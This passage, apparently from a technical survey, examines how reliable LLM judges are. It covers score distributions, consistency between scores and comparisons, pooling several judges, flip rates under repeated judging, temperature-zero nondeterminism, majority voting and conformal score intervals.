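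We can also compare A and B by drawing one score at random from each distribution. B gets a 5 with probability 0.4, which beats any score A can get. B gets a 4 with probability 0.6, which beats A only when A gets a 1, adding 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B therefore wins 64% of the draws, the two tie in the other 36%, and A never wins. Counting ties as half, B's share is 82%. This assumes the two draws are independent, which is a simplification if the judge is unsure how strict to be but would be equally strict with both.

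*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares several ways of turning such distributions into preferences. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, or 77%. The cases reuse the same judges and datasets in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments, but the mean needs no extra model calls once the probabilities are available. Part of its advantage probably comes from rarely producing ties, which are common when scores are whole numbers.

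They also tested the comparison by draws, which they call the probability of superiority. It prefers A to B when A would win more often than it would lose:

P(A > B) = Σ p_A(s) × p_B(t), over all pairs of scores where s is higher than t

Their risk-averse mean starts from the ordinary mean and subtracts a penalty for probability that lies below it. The penalty is the lower semi-deviation, which is like a standard deviation except that scores above the mean count as zero:

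risk-averse mean = mean − √( Σ p(s) × max(mean − s, 0)² )

The table adds two more invented responses to show where the methods disagree.

| Response | Scores and probabilities | Mode | Mean | Standard deviation | Risk-averse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (60%), 1 (40%) | 4 | 2.8 | 1.47 | 1.66 |
| B | 4 (60%), 5 (40%) | 4 | 4.4 | 0.49 | 4.09 |
| C | 3 (100%) | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| D | 5 (55%), 1 (45%) | 5 | 3.2 | 1.99 | 1.72 |

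The mode and the probability of superiority both rank A above C, because A wins 60% of the draws. The mean ranks C above A, because A's losses are large. Even the mean ranks D above C, and only the risk-averse mean ranks C higher, for its safe score of 3.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that risk aversion often improved performance. A plausible reason is that when a judge assigns a 45% probability to a score of 1, it has often partly detected a serious flaw, and people penalize serious flaws heavily. Still, the right method depends on what the score is for. D may be fine for drafting jokes, but someone choosing a model to answer medical questions should prefer C. Comparing means also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which few rubrics guarantee. The probability of superiority doesn't require that assumption.

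### When scores and comparisons disagree

Throwing away the distribution can also make a judge contradict itself. For example, it might give responses A and B a 4 each when it scores them separately, but it will probably prefer B when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this a score-comparison inconsistency. It counts a pair as inconsistent if the higher-scored response doesn't win the comparison, or if two responses with equal scores don't tie.

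They also look for contradictions among the comparisons. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may call A and B a tie and B and C a tie but still prefer A to C. The second kind makes up most of the contradictions they found. It arises easily because evaluators usually handle position bias by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdicts differ, so many ties only reflect a change in the judge's verdict between the two runs.

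Their method, TrustJudge, deals with the first problem by using a 100-point scale and taking the mean of the score distribution. For comparisons, it combines the two orders much as SCOPE does, but also counts ties. It adds up the probability of each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie) across both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total.

Suppose the judge gives A 55%, B 35% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10% when B comes first. The usual method counts only the most likely verdict in each order, so A and B win once each and the result is a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so A wins.

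Wang, Song and colleagues tested this on responses to the prompts of MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The table shows the share of response pairs whose scores contradict their comparison, the share of five-response groups whose comparisons contradict each other, and the share of comparisons that match the human-reviewed reference. Each cell gives the result for the usual method, then for TrustJudge.

| Judge | Score against comparison | Contradictory groups of five | Correct comparisons |
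|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

The drop in contradictions is less impressive than it looks because, by the paper's definition, equal scores conflict with any comparison that has a winner. A method that almost never produces equal scores therefore removes those conflicts automatically. Breaking ties in comparisons also removes most of the contradictions that ties cause, no matter how the ties are broken.

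Accuracy is the better test, and it improved for every judge, though by only 1.2 percentage points for the strongest open judge. But here too, a tie counts as an error whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also have raised accuracy. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

Most of the improvement in scores seems to come from using the probabilities at all. G-Eval, an older method that also sums over the scores but doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, had already reduced conflicts for Llama-3.1-70B from 23.3% to 15.8%. In a smaller test by type of task, mathematics was the only category where the mean did no better than the plain score (19.6% conflicts against 19.4%).

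In the example above, TrustJudge's winner had an average probability of 47.5% against 42.5%, which is only a slight preference. Wang, Song and colleagues recommend a small positive tolerance, so that a pair counts as a tie when the gap between the top outcomes is small enough. Anyone who needs a consistent ranking can break every tie, but judging whether two responses really differ requires keeping the margin.

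### Pooling the distributions of several judges

Developers who use several judges usually average their scores. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) instead pools the judges' distributions and then computes a score, because two judges can both report a 4 when one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it across 3, 4 and 5, and the first arguably deserves more influence on that item.

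JudgeMoE has two parts. A small neural network, trained on human scores, looks at the judges' distributions for an item and gives each judge a weight. The weights for an item add up to 1. A formula then combines the distributions by a weighted geometric mean. With w_j as the weight of judge j and p_j(s) as the probability it gives to score s:

pooled probability of s ∝ ( Π p_j(s)^(w_j) )^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means the results still need dividing by their total. T is a temperature, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.7 to sharpen the pooled distribution. The final score is the mean of that distribution.

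A geometric mean favours scores that the judges agree on, but it also lets one judge all but rule out a score by giving it a probability near zero. Suppose two judges have equal weight and T is 1. The first gives a 5 a probability of 0.7 and a 4 a probability of 0.3, while the second gives them 0.001 and 0.999. An ordinary average would give the 5 a probability of 35%. The geometric mean gives it √(0.7 × 0.001) / (√(0.7 × 0.001) + √(0.3 × 0.999)), which is less than 5%. This helps if the second judge has found a real flaw but hurts if it is overconfident.

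Liu and colleagues pooled six small judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters on ten combinations of dataset and score scale. They measured Spearman correlation with human scores, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Pooling with JudgeMoE gave an average correlation of 0.383. Pooling with equal weights gave 0.304, worse than the best single judge at 0.341. The 95% interval for JudgeMoE's gain over equal weights was 0.039 to 0.119. For its gain over the best single judge, the interval was −0.007 to 0.088, which includes zero.

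With six more combinations added, JudgeMoE was ahead of the best single judge in 12 of 16, by 0.039 on average (one-sided p = 0.009). Several combinations share the same data, so the p-value is somewhat too low. But the comparison also favours the single judge, because it picks the best one separately for each combination, which a developer could not do without already having the answers. The advantage is probably real but small, and it depends on having human scores to train the weights.

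The limited gain makes sense because the judges made similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.78 between two judges' errors. Averaging six equally accurate judges whose errors are this correlated removes only about 19% of the error variance, compared with 83% if their errors were independent.

Adding a judge can make the pool worse. On a translation test with a five-point scale, the full pool had a correlation of 0.038, and retraining it with just the two best judges raised this to 0.165. On the ten-point version, COMET, a metric built for translation, reached 0.433 by itself, but a pool that included it reached only 0.162.

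One of the paper's side experiments measures how much of the distribution is needed, which is useful to know even with a single judge. When the weighting network was given only each judge's most likely score, the correlation was 0.263. With only the means it was 0.310, and with both it was 0.367. Adding summaries of the probabilities, such as entropy, raised it to 0.378, but that gain is small enough to be due to chance. So most of the information missing from the most likely score is in the mean.

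The distribution also depends on how the developer asks for it. Liu and colleagues tried five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one pairing of judge and dataset. Standard deviations are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge, prompt and scale.

### Does written reasoning remove doubt or hide it?

All these methods need a distribution with some spread, but a judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict often produces very little. Xie and colleagues saw average confidence rise to almost 1 when the judge reasoned first. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that the spread collapsed, often with lower accuracy.

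One possible explanation is that the reasoning resolves the judge's uncertainty. Checking the steps of a proof, for example, can give the judge good grounds for certainty that it lacked at first glance. Another is that the reasoning discards information, because the final token reflects only what follows from the one argument the judge wrote.

The second reading has a simple mathematical basis. A judge's overall probability for a verdict is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

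p(verdict) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(verdict, given that reasoning)

Suppose 70% of the arguments that a judge might write lead to a 4 and 30% lead to a 2, and each makes the judge 99% sure of its conclusion. Any single run will report 99% confidence, but the judge's overall probability for a 4 is only about 70%. The remaining uncertainty appears as disagreement between runs. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges which reason first do remain noisy from sample to sample. To capture the uncertainty that a single run misses, the paper's method pools many runs comparing two responses and uses both the margin between the responses and the share of ties, since a narrow majority is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

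Yet reasoning makes some judges better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges which reason first are more accurate than those which don't, in several languages. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models, in three sizes, with and without reasoning, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Across three benchmarks, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made judgements worse.

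Zhang and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, and it made the judgement worse when it led the judge to consider irrelevant details.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found, by contrast, that most judges became less consistent even on clear-cut comparisons when told to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. These results are about consistency and don't show how accuracy changed.

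*TrustJudge* offers limited evidence on this dispute. Wang, Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The second model's scores conflicted with its comparisons in 59% of pairs, against 30% for the original. They suspect the extra training damaged the model's ability to judge. Because their prompts told both models to explain before giving a verdict, the result doesn't show the effect of writing an explanation.

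Their examples also show that the collapse does not always happen. In one, the judge wrote that the second of two travel posts was much better than the first, but then gave "B" a probability of only 64%.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to run the same judge on the same human-labelled items in three ways: without reasoning, with one reasoning run, and with many reasoning runs pooled into one distribution. If reasoning removes doubt, the pooled distribution should be narrow and the verdicts should be right about as often as it implies. If single runs hide the doubt, the pooled distribution should be wide again and should predict errors better than any single run. A worse result would be a narrow pooled distribution with verdicts that are still often wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to that in Tian and colleagues' test of repeated answers.

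Such a test should score the judge without reasoning on its full distribution of judgements. Zhang and colleagues compared only final choices, so their results show that reasoning improves the chosen verdict in some fields, but not whether it would still do better than the mean of the distribution from a judge that answers directly.

The evidence so far favours having the judge reason first on mathematics, code and anything else it can check, where the gain in accuracy is worth the lost spread in its judgements. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning helped in pairwise ranking and with smaller judges. When a capable judge scores the general quality of a response, answering directly and taking the mean seems a better default, and it uses much less compute.

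### What a wide distribution means

A wide or two-peaked distribution shows that the judge is uncertain, but not why. If response A, with its 4 or 1, answers a legal question fluently but relies on a case the judge can't identify, the item is hard, and giving the judge the correct answer should narrow the distribution. If response A is a polite refusal and the rubric doesn't specify whether refusals count as failures, the rubric is vague, and a clearer one should help. If response A is a joke that some people enjoy and others find offensive, nothing needs fixing, and both peaks may accurately reflect people's opinions.

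If a judge with ordinary training assigns 60% probability to a 4, there is no reason to expect that 60% of people would give a 4. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) compared judges' distributions with those of human raters using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as the judge gives less probability to scores that people chose. Without special training, both open and proprietary models typically exceeded 2.0. The divergence would be about 2.0 (with natural logarithms) if people were evenly split between a 2 and a 4 and the judge gave 99.5% to one of those scores and 0.5% to the other.

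Training can reduce the mismatch. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, judges fine-tuned on the full spread of human ratings consistently matched those ratings more closely than judges fine-tuned on one label per item, without losing accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, fine-tuned judges to state the probability that a given population would prefer one response to another. The probabilities became better calibrated and depended much less on the order of the responses, and the judges did as well as before on tasks with objective answers.

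Reasoning also affects how well models predict the variation in human labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 set-ups across three tasks. Models did worse if they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step improved its predictions. This suggests that the harm comes largely from training a model to find a single right answer, which doesn't suit questions that lack one.

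Human disagreement also affects how accurate a judge appears. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the most common label 75.5% of the time on turns where that label had two votes, compared with 80% on turns where it had three or four. The paper describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement. That seems too strong for a rise of 4.5 points, especially as the corresponding human figure rose from 0.47 to 0.69. With so small a difference, the judge's errors would be a poor guide to where people disagree.

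*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that such comparisons between judges and people are often unfair. Researchers usually compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several raters, but compare the human raters with one another. The judge's task is easier because pooling cancels out some of the raters' noise. If five raters correlate at 0.5 with one another, a judge that behaves like a sixth rater will correlate at about 0.65 with their average and appear to outperform people. The paper's remedy is to hold out one rater and compare that person with the median of the others, separately for items with high, partial and low agreement.

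Sometimes whole groups of raters disagree with each other. SummEval, a standard set of 1,600 summaries, has ratings from three experts and from five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't random, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A judge's agreement with "human raters" is therefore agreement with a particular panel.

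Even a single rater may think that more than one rating is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that forcing raters to choose one can change which judge scores best. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 50 have one correct rating and 50 have two defensible ones. Judge X is right on 45 of the clear responses and gives a defensible rating on all the others, but on 25 of those it picks the rating that fewer raters chose. Judge Y is right on 40 of the clear responses, picks the more popular rating on 45 of the others, and gives an indefensible rating on the last 5. Judge Y scores higher, 85 to 70, if only the more popular rating counts as correct, but Judge X scores higher, 95 to 85, if either defensible rating counts.

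Y scores higher than X, 85 to 70, when they are compared against a single label per response, but X scores higher, 95 to 85, when every defensible rating counts. Researchers can see this difference only if they ask raters for all the ratings they would accept, because forced choices don't show whether a rater who picked a 4 would also have accepted a 3.

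## How verdicts and rankings change when the judging is repeated

Having a judge grade the same responses again shows how often its verdicts change and whether those changes are enough to reorder a ranking. Like agreement used as a measure of confidence, repeated grading reveals run-to-run noise but not bias.

### Flip rates and intraclass correlation

Published work uses "flip rate" in two senses. Suppose a judge compares the same two responses ten times and prefers A eight times and B twice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so here it is 20%. Ayyagari defines it as the share of all possible pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 16 of them combine an A with a B, so the flip rate is 36%.

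When only two verdicts are possible, one measure converts into the other. If m is the minority share, the probability that two runs disagree is:

disagreement = 2m(1 − m)

A minority share of 14% gives 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24%. The formula slightly underestimates when there are few runs (it gives 32% for the ten runs above), but the error shrinks as the number of runs grows.

The conversion from minority share to disagreement works for a single item but not for an average across items. If a judge has a minority share of 0% on one question and 28% on another, the average disagreement is 20%, but converting the average share of 14% would give 24%. Some papers also use "flip rate" for a different test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a "position flip rate", the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two responses swap places.

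An average flip rate can come from many items whose verdicts change occasionally or a few whose verdicts change often, so Ayyagari splits it into two factors, the share of items whose verdict ever changed and the average flip rate on those items. For Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, these were 12.5% and 39.6%, which multiply to 4.9%. The judge gave the same verdict every time on seven items out of eight, but its verdicts changed often on the rest. The first factor grows with the number of runs, because each run is another chance for a verdict to change, so it can only be compared between studies that used the same number of runs.

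For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between repeated scores of one item)

One measure of a judge's consistency is 1 if the judge repeats every score exactly and 0 if all the differences between scores are noise. Yagubyan had judges score each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10 and found values of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

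These values depend on the responses as well as on the judge. Across the two judges, repeated scores of one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With that much noise, the intraclass correlation is 0.58 if the standard deviation between responses is 0.7, and 0.92 if it is 2. Yagubyan's responses were nearly all good, which makes both judges look worse than they would on a more varied test. For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating such values as a property of the judge.

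### Close comparisons judged 50 times

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of responses to 29 questions in ten categories. Each pair had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and each judge compared it 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts flipped, meaning they went against the judge's own majority for that question. The judges' median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, because most flips came from a minority of questions. Of the 58 combinations of judge and question, 25 had no flips and 16 had flip rates above 20%.

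The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task. Picking verdicts at random would have given about 67%, because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan calls the 56% rate worse than a 50/50 split, but that comparison leaves out ties.

Two features of the design make the flips more frequent than run-to-run noise alone would. First, the order of the responses was random in each trial. A judge that always prefers the response shown first would then choose each response about half the time, so its flip rate would be near 50% even though it would never change its verdict if the order stayed the same. The 13.6% therefore mixes run-to-run noise with position bias. The paper's estimate of position bias doesn't help separate them, because the paper uses the label A both for the response shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote.

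In a further test at temperature zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in OpenAI's computing. But if the presentation order still changed between trials, as the description suggests, position bias could explain some of these flips too.

Second, Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of responses that were close in quality. The judges gave the two sets average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Flip rates were below 5% on knowledge and role-play tasks, but GPT-4o-mini's reached 39% on coding. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that repeatability depends on the task. Qwen 3 nearly reached the usual threshold for good self-agreement on one test of summaries, but on MT-Bench it gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

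To find out how many votes a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched that of the full set. On average, a single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three votes reached 90%, and 11 votes reached 95%. The number of votes needed varied widely between questions. On the 14 more stable ones, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

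The 50-trial verdict is the judge's own majority vote, so a verdict that matches it can still be wrong. On the closest questions, that majority can also change when the 50 trials are repeated. If a judge prefers A 54% of the time, B will get more votes in about a quarter of 50-trial sets. "Too close to call" is a more accurate answer to such a question, so collecting dozens of votes on it makes little sense.

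### What repeated judging does to a leaderboard

Ayyagari tested how repeatable whole leaderboards are. Four judges, all run at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, graded ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. Each judge graded the same stored responses ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each response with one from a fixed reference model, always in the same order, so position bias could not cause verdicts to flip. On MT-Bench, it scored each response from 1 to 10.

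The table gives the share of run pairs that disagree. For MT-Bench, two runs disagree if they order two models differently on a first-turn question, including when only one of the runs has them tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
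| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval run early to save money. On Arena-Hard, the judges' overall flip rates differed about 40-fold, almost entirely because some judges changed their verdicts on many more items than others. On the items where verdicts changed, every judge's flip rate was between 34% and 40%, close to the 40.7% that ten runs would give if every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common.

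These rates are much lower than Yagubyan's, and the difference in definitions makes the gap look smaller than it is. Converting Yagubyan's published flip rates question by question gives a disagreement of about 18%, compared with about 5% for Gemini on the two pairwise tests. Yagubyan's test used a higher temperature, random order and close pairs, which probably explain most of the difference.

Haiku's near-perfect consistency also needs some caution. Ayyagari did not disable caching, which returns a stored answer when the same request arrives again. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeated verdicts were at first exact copies for this reason. Caching can't explain all of Haiku's result, since a few verdicts did change, but it may have hidden others. The comparisons also matter. In a pilot, Haiku judged two sibling models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and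 its flip rate was 2.9%. The main Arena-Hard test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference, which probably made many verdicts easy. (The pilot also extracted verdicts in a different way.)

Most of this noise averages out over a whole test. For win-or-lose verdicts, the judge variance is half the disagreement rate, so Gemini's 4.94% disagreement rate gives a variance of about 0.025. Over 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a model's win rate between runs is therefore √(0.025 / 500), or 0.7 percentage points. Sampling error from the prompts is about three times as large.

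Across each judge's ten runs, no model switched between beating the reference and losing to it, and each judge always ranked the same model first. Gemini's top three and top five also never changed on the two pairwise tests. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard, however, differed in at least 51% of run pairs. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of them, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and even its rare flips could swap them.

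A ranking that stays the same each time the judging is repeated can still be unreliable. Ayyagari simulated new tests by drawing prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and picking one of the ten verdicts for each. Two models next to each other in the ranking counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 simulations. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval. Removing the judge's noise from the simulation left both counts unchanged, so the uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of prompts. Judge noise alone would have left three pairs unresolved on Arena-Hard and two on AlpacaEval, but most of these seem to be pairs that prompt sampling also left unresolved.

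Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings that an informed reader might expect, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. The expected orderings came from how companies position their models, model generations, public leaderboards and, in two cases, Ayyagari's own guesses. Because they weren't published results, the check can't show what share of published comparisons would hold up under repeated judging.

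The seven failures also have different causes. In three, the judges disagreed about the winner. For example, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B. This may be self-preference, or it may reflect how judges treat incomplete answers, since a length limit truncated about 13% of the Arena-Hard responses. In two others, all the judges favoured the expected winner overall, but one judge reversed the order in some runs. In the last two, every judge preferred the other model in every run, so the expectation may have been wrong. If we count only the majority of each judge's runs, ten of the 15 expectations held.

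One of the reversals can be explained simply by a lead that was smaller than the variation between runs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick's win rate was 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B's was 39.3%. With Gemini's flip rate and 805 prompts, the difference between two models varies by about 0.8 points from run to run. A 0.3-point lead should then reverse in about 36% of runs, and this one reversed in four out of ten.

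### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts

A model's verdict can change when the judging is repeated, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the scores can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. For example, with three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

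A program that always adds numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone wouldn't make the verdicts vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to explain why the order changes. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the routines that run on their graphics chips may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A judge's calculations can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

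The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The judge then continues from a different word, and the rest of its text can differ too. If the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, this can happen at many points along the way.

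Besides batching, possible causes include the number and type of chips and the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that outputs change with these too. Ayyagari could not see inside the servers and treats all these mechanisms as hypotheses.

People who run their own models can remove the effect of batching, but doing so lowers throughput. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch and got identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5%, which another team later reduced to about 34%. Customers of a commercial service usually can't remove the effect themselves.

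Agreement between repeated calls can also be falsely reassuring, because the verdict may still depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B compare responses under 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between repeated calls from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of dependence on the wording rose nearly fivefold.

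Suppose that at a nonzero temperature, a judge prefers A 60% of the time under one wording of the prompt and 40% of the time under another. At temperature zero, it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. The comparison is still as close as before, but someone who repeats only one of the prompts will get the same verdict every time. Repeats at a higher temperature are more informative for finding close calls.

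### What majority voting repairs and what it makes worse

A common response to flips is to collect several verdicts and keep the most frequent one. If a judge is right with probability p each time, and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.8 that is 90%, and with 11 votes it is 99%. But voting helps only when p is above 0.5. If a bias makes the judge wrong more often than right on some item, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

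Suppose a judge compares two models on 100 prompts, and each model truly has the better response on 50. One model tends to write longer responses, and on 20 of the prompts where its response is worse, the length misleads the judge. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Prompts | Chance that the longer-winded model wins, one verdict | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 where it is better | 90% | almost 100% |
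| 30 where it is worse | 20% | 1% |
| 20 where it is worse but much longer | 60% | 75% |
| **Win rate over all 100** | **63%** | **65%** |
| **Verdicts that are right** | **77%** | **85%** |

Majority voting makes more of the verdicts correct, but it also moves the win rate further from the true 50%. With one verdict per prompt, random errors in favour of the model with shorter responses offset part of the bias. Voting removes those errors and so strengthens the moderate preference for long responses. With unlimited votes, the win rate would reach 70%. Averaging the 11 verdicts on each prompt, instead of keeping only the majority, would leave the expected win rate at 63%. Because averaging would keep the bias from growing, though not remove it, it seems the better choice for producing a score. Majority voting makes more sense when a developer needs a decision on each item.

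Real LLM judges can be both very consistent and clearly biased. Among 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B had test-retest reliability above 0.95. The share of comparisons won by the response in the first position differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order with either judge would mostly produce the same biased verdict.

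Splitting the votes equally between the two orders helps, because a judge that chooses only by position then produces a tie. The result then depends on how developers count ties. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen produced more ties in such votes at lower temperatures. Changing only the rule for ties shifted the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

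By the variance formula, one verdict per prompt is always the best use of a fixed number of verdicts if a new prompt and its response cost nothing. Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because experts have to write them. The best number of verdicts per prompt is:

r = √(k × judge variance / other variance)

Here k is the cost of a new prompt and its response, divided by the cost of one verdict. The other variance is the item variance plus the response variance.

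The judge variance can be estimated from the flip rate. At a win rate near 50%, the total variance of a single verdict is about 0.25. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the judge variance is 0.025, which leaves 0.225 for differences between prompts. A second verdict on each prompt is then worthwhile only if a new prompt costs more than 18 times as much as a verdict. For the noisier judges in Yagubyan's test, a disagreement rate of 18% gives a judge variance of 0.09, and the threshold falls to about 3.6 times.

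Many developers use a public test and can't add prompts to it. For them, it is usually better to have the graded model write a new response for each repeat, which averages out the response variance along with the judge's noise. This can matter a great deal when comparing two similar models, because much of the variation in prompt difficulty then cancels. On a coding test that uses no judge, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared training runs that started from the same model and found that the noise from a model's varying answers was about six times the noise from the choice of questions.

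The calculation changes when individual verdicts matter more than the average, as when a developer chooses which responses to keep as training data. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more repeats to the items whose scores vary most. A simple version would collect three verdicts on each item and eight more whenever the three disagree. With 500 comparisons and a 5% flip rate, about 37 items would need the extra verdicts, for a total of about 1,800 instead of the 5,500 needed to judge every item 11 times. Items on which the judge is consistently wrong would never receive the extra verdicts.

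All these rules require an estimate of the judge's noise, which a single run can't provide. Anand found that only about one paper in five states whether its authors repeated the evaluation. A small pilot is enough to start with. Ayyagari's two pilots, with ten runs on 50 and 80 prompts, cost about $33 together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to use the variances from such a pilot to predict the reliability of larger designs, including those with several judges or wordings.

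Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times for every published leaderboard entry. Repeated runs measure instability well, but they are an inefficient way to make the average more precise. If more prompts are available, it makes more sense to repeat the judging on a small subset and use the rest of the budget for new prompts.

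## Score intervals, and rules for passing uncertain cases on

An LLM judge can give the same score every time and still be far from the rating people would give. Conformal prediction estimates the size of this gap from responses that people have already rated, and uses it to put a margin around each new score. Selective judging uses similar labels to decide which verdicts to accept and which cases to pass on to a stronger judge or a person.

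### Putting an interval around a score

Suppose people have rated 99 responses from 1 to 5, and a developer wants intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time. Conformal prediction takes four steps:

1. The judge scores the same 99 responses.
2. The developer measures how far each score is from the human rating, ignoring the direction.
3. The developer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the margin.
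4. Every new score gets that margin on both sides.

If the 90th smallest error is 1.2, a new score of 4 gets an interval from 2.8 to 5.2, which the developer cuts off at 5, the top of the scale.

With n labelled responses and a target of 90%, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where:

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

The "+ 1" stands for the new response. If it is the same kind of response as the 99 labelled ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This works for any judge, however biased, because a poor judge gets wide intervals. Reaching 90% takes at least 9 labelled responses, and reaching 95% takes at least 19.

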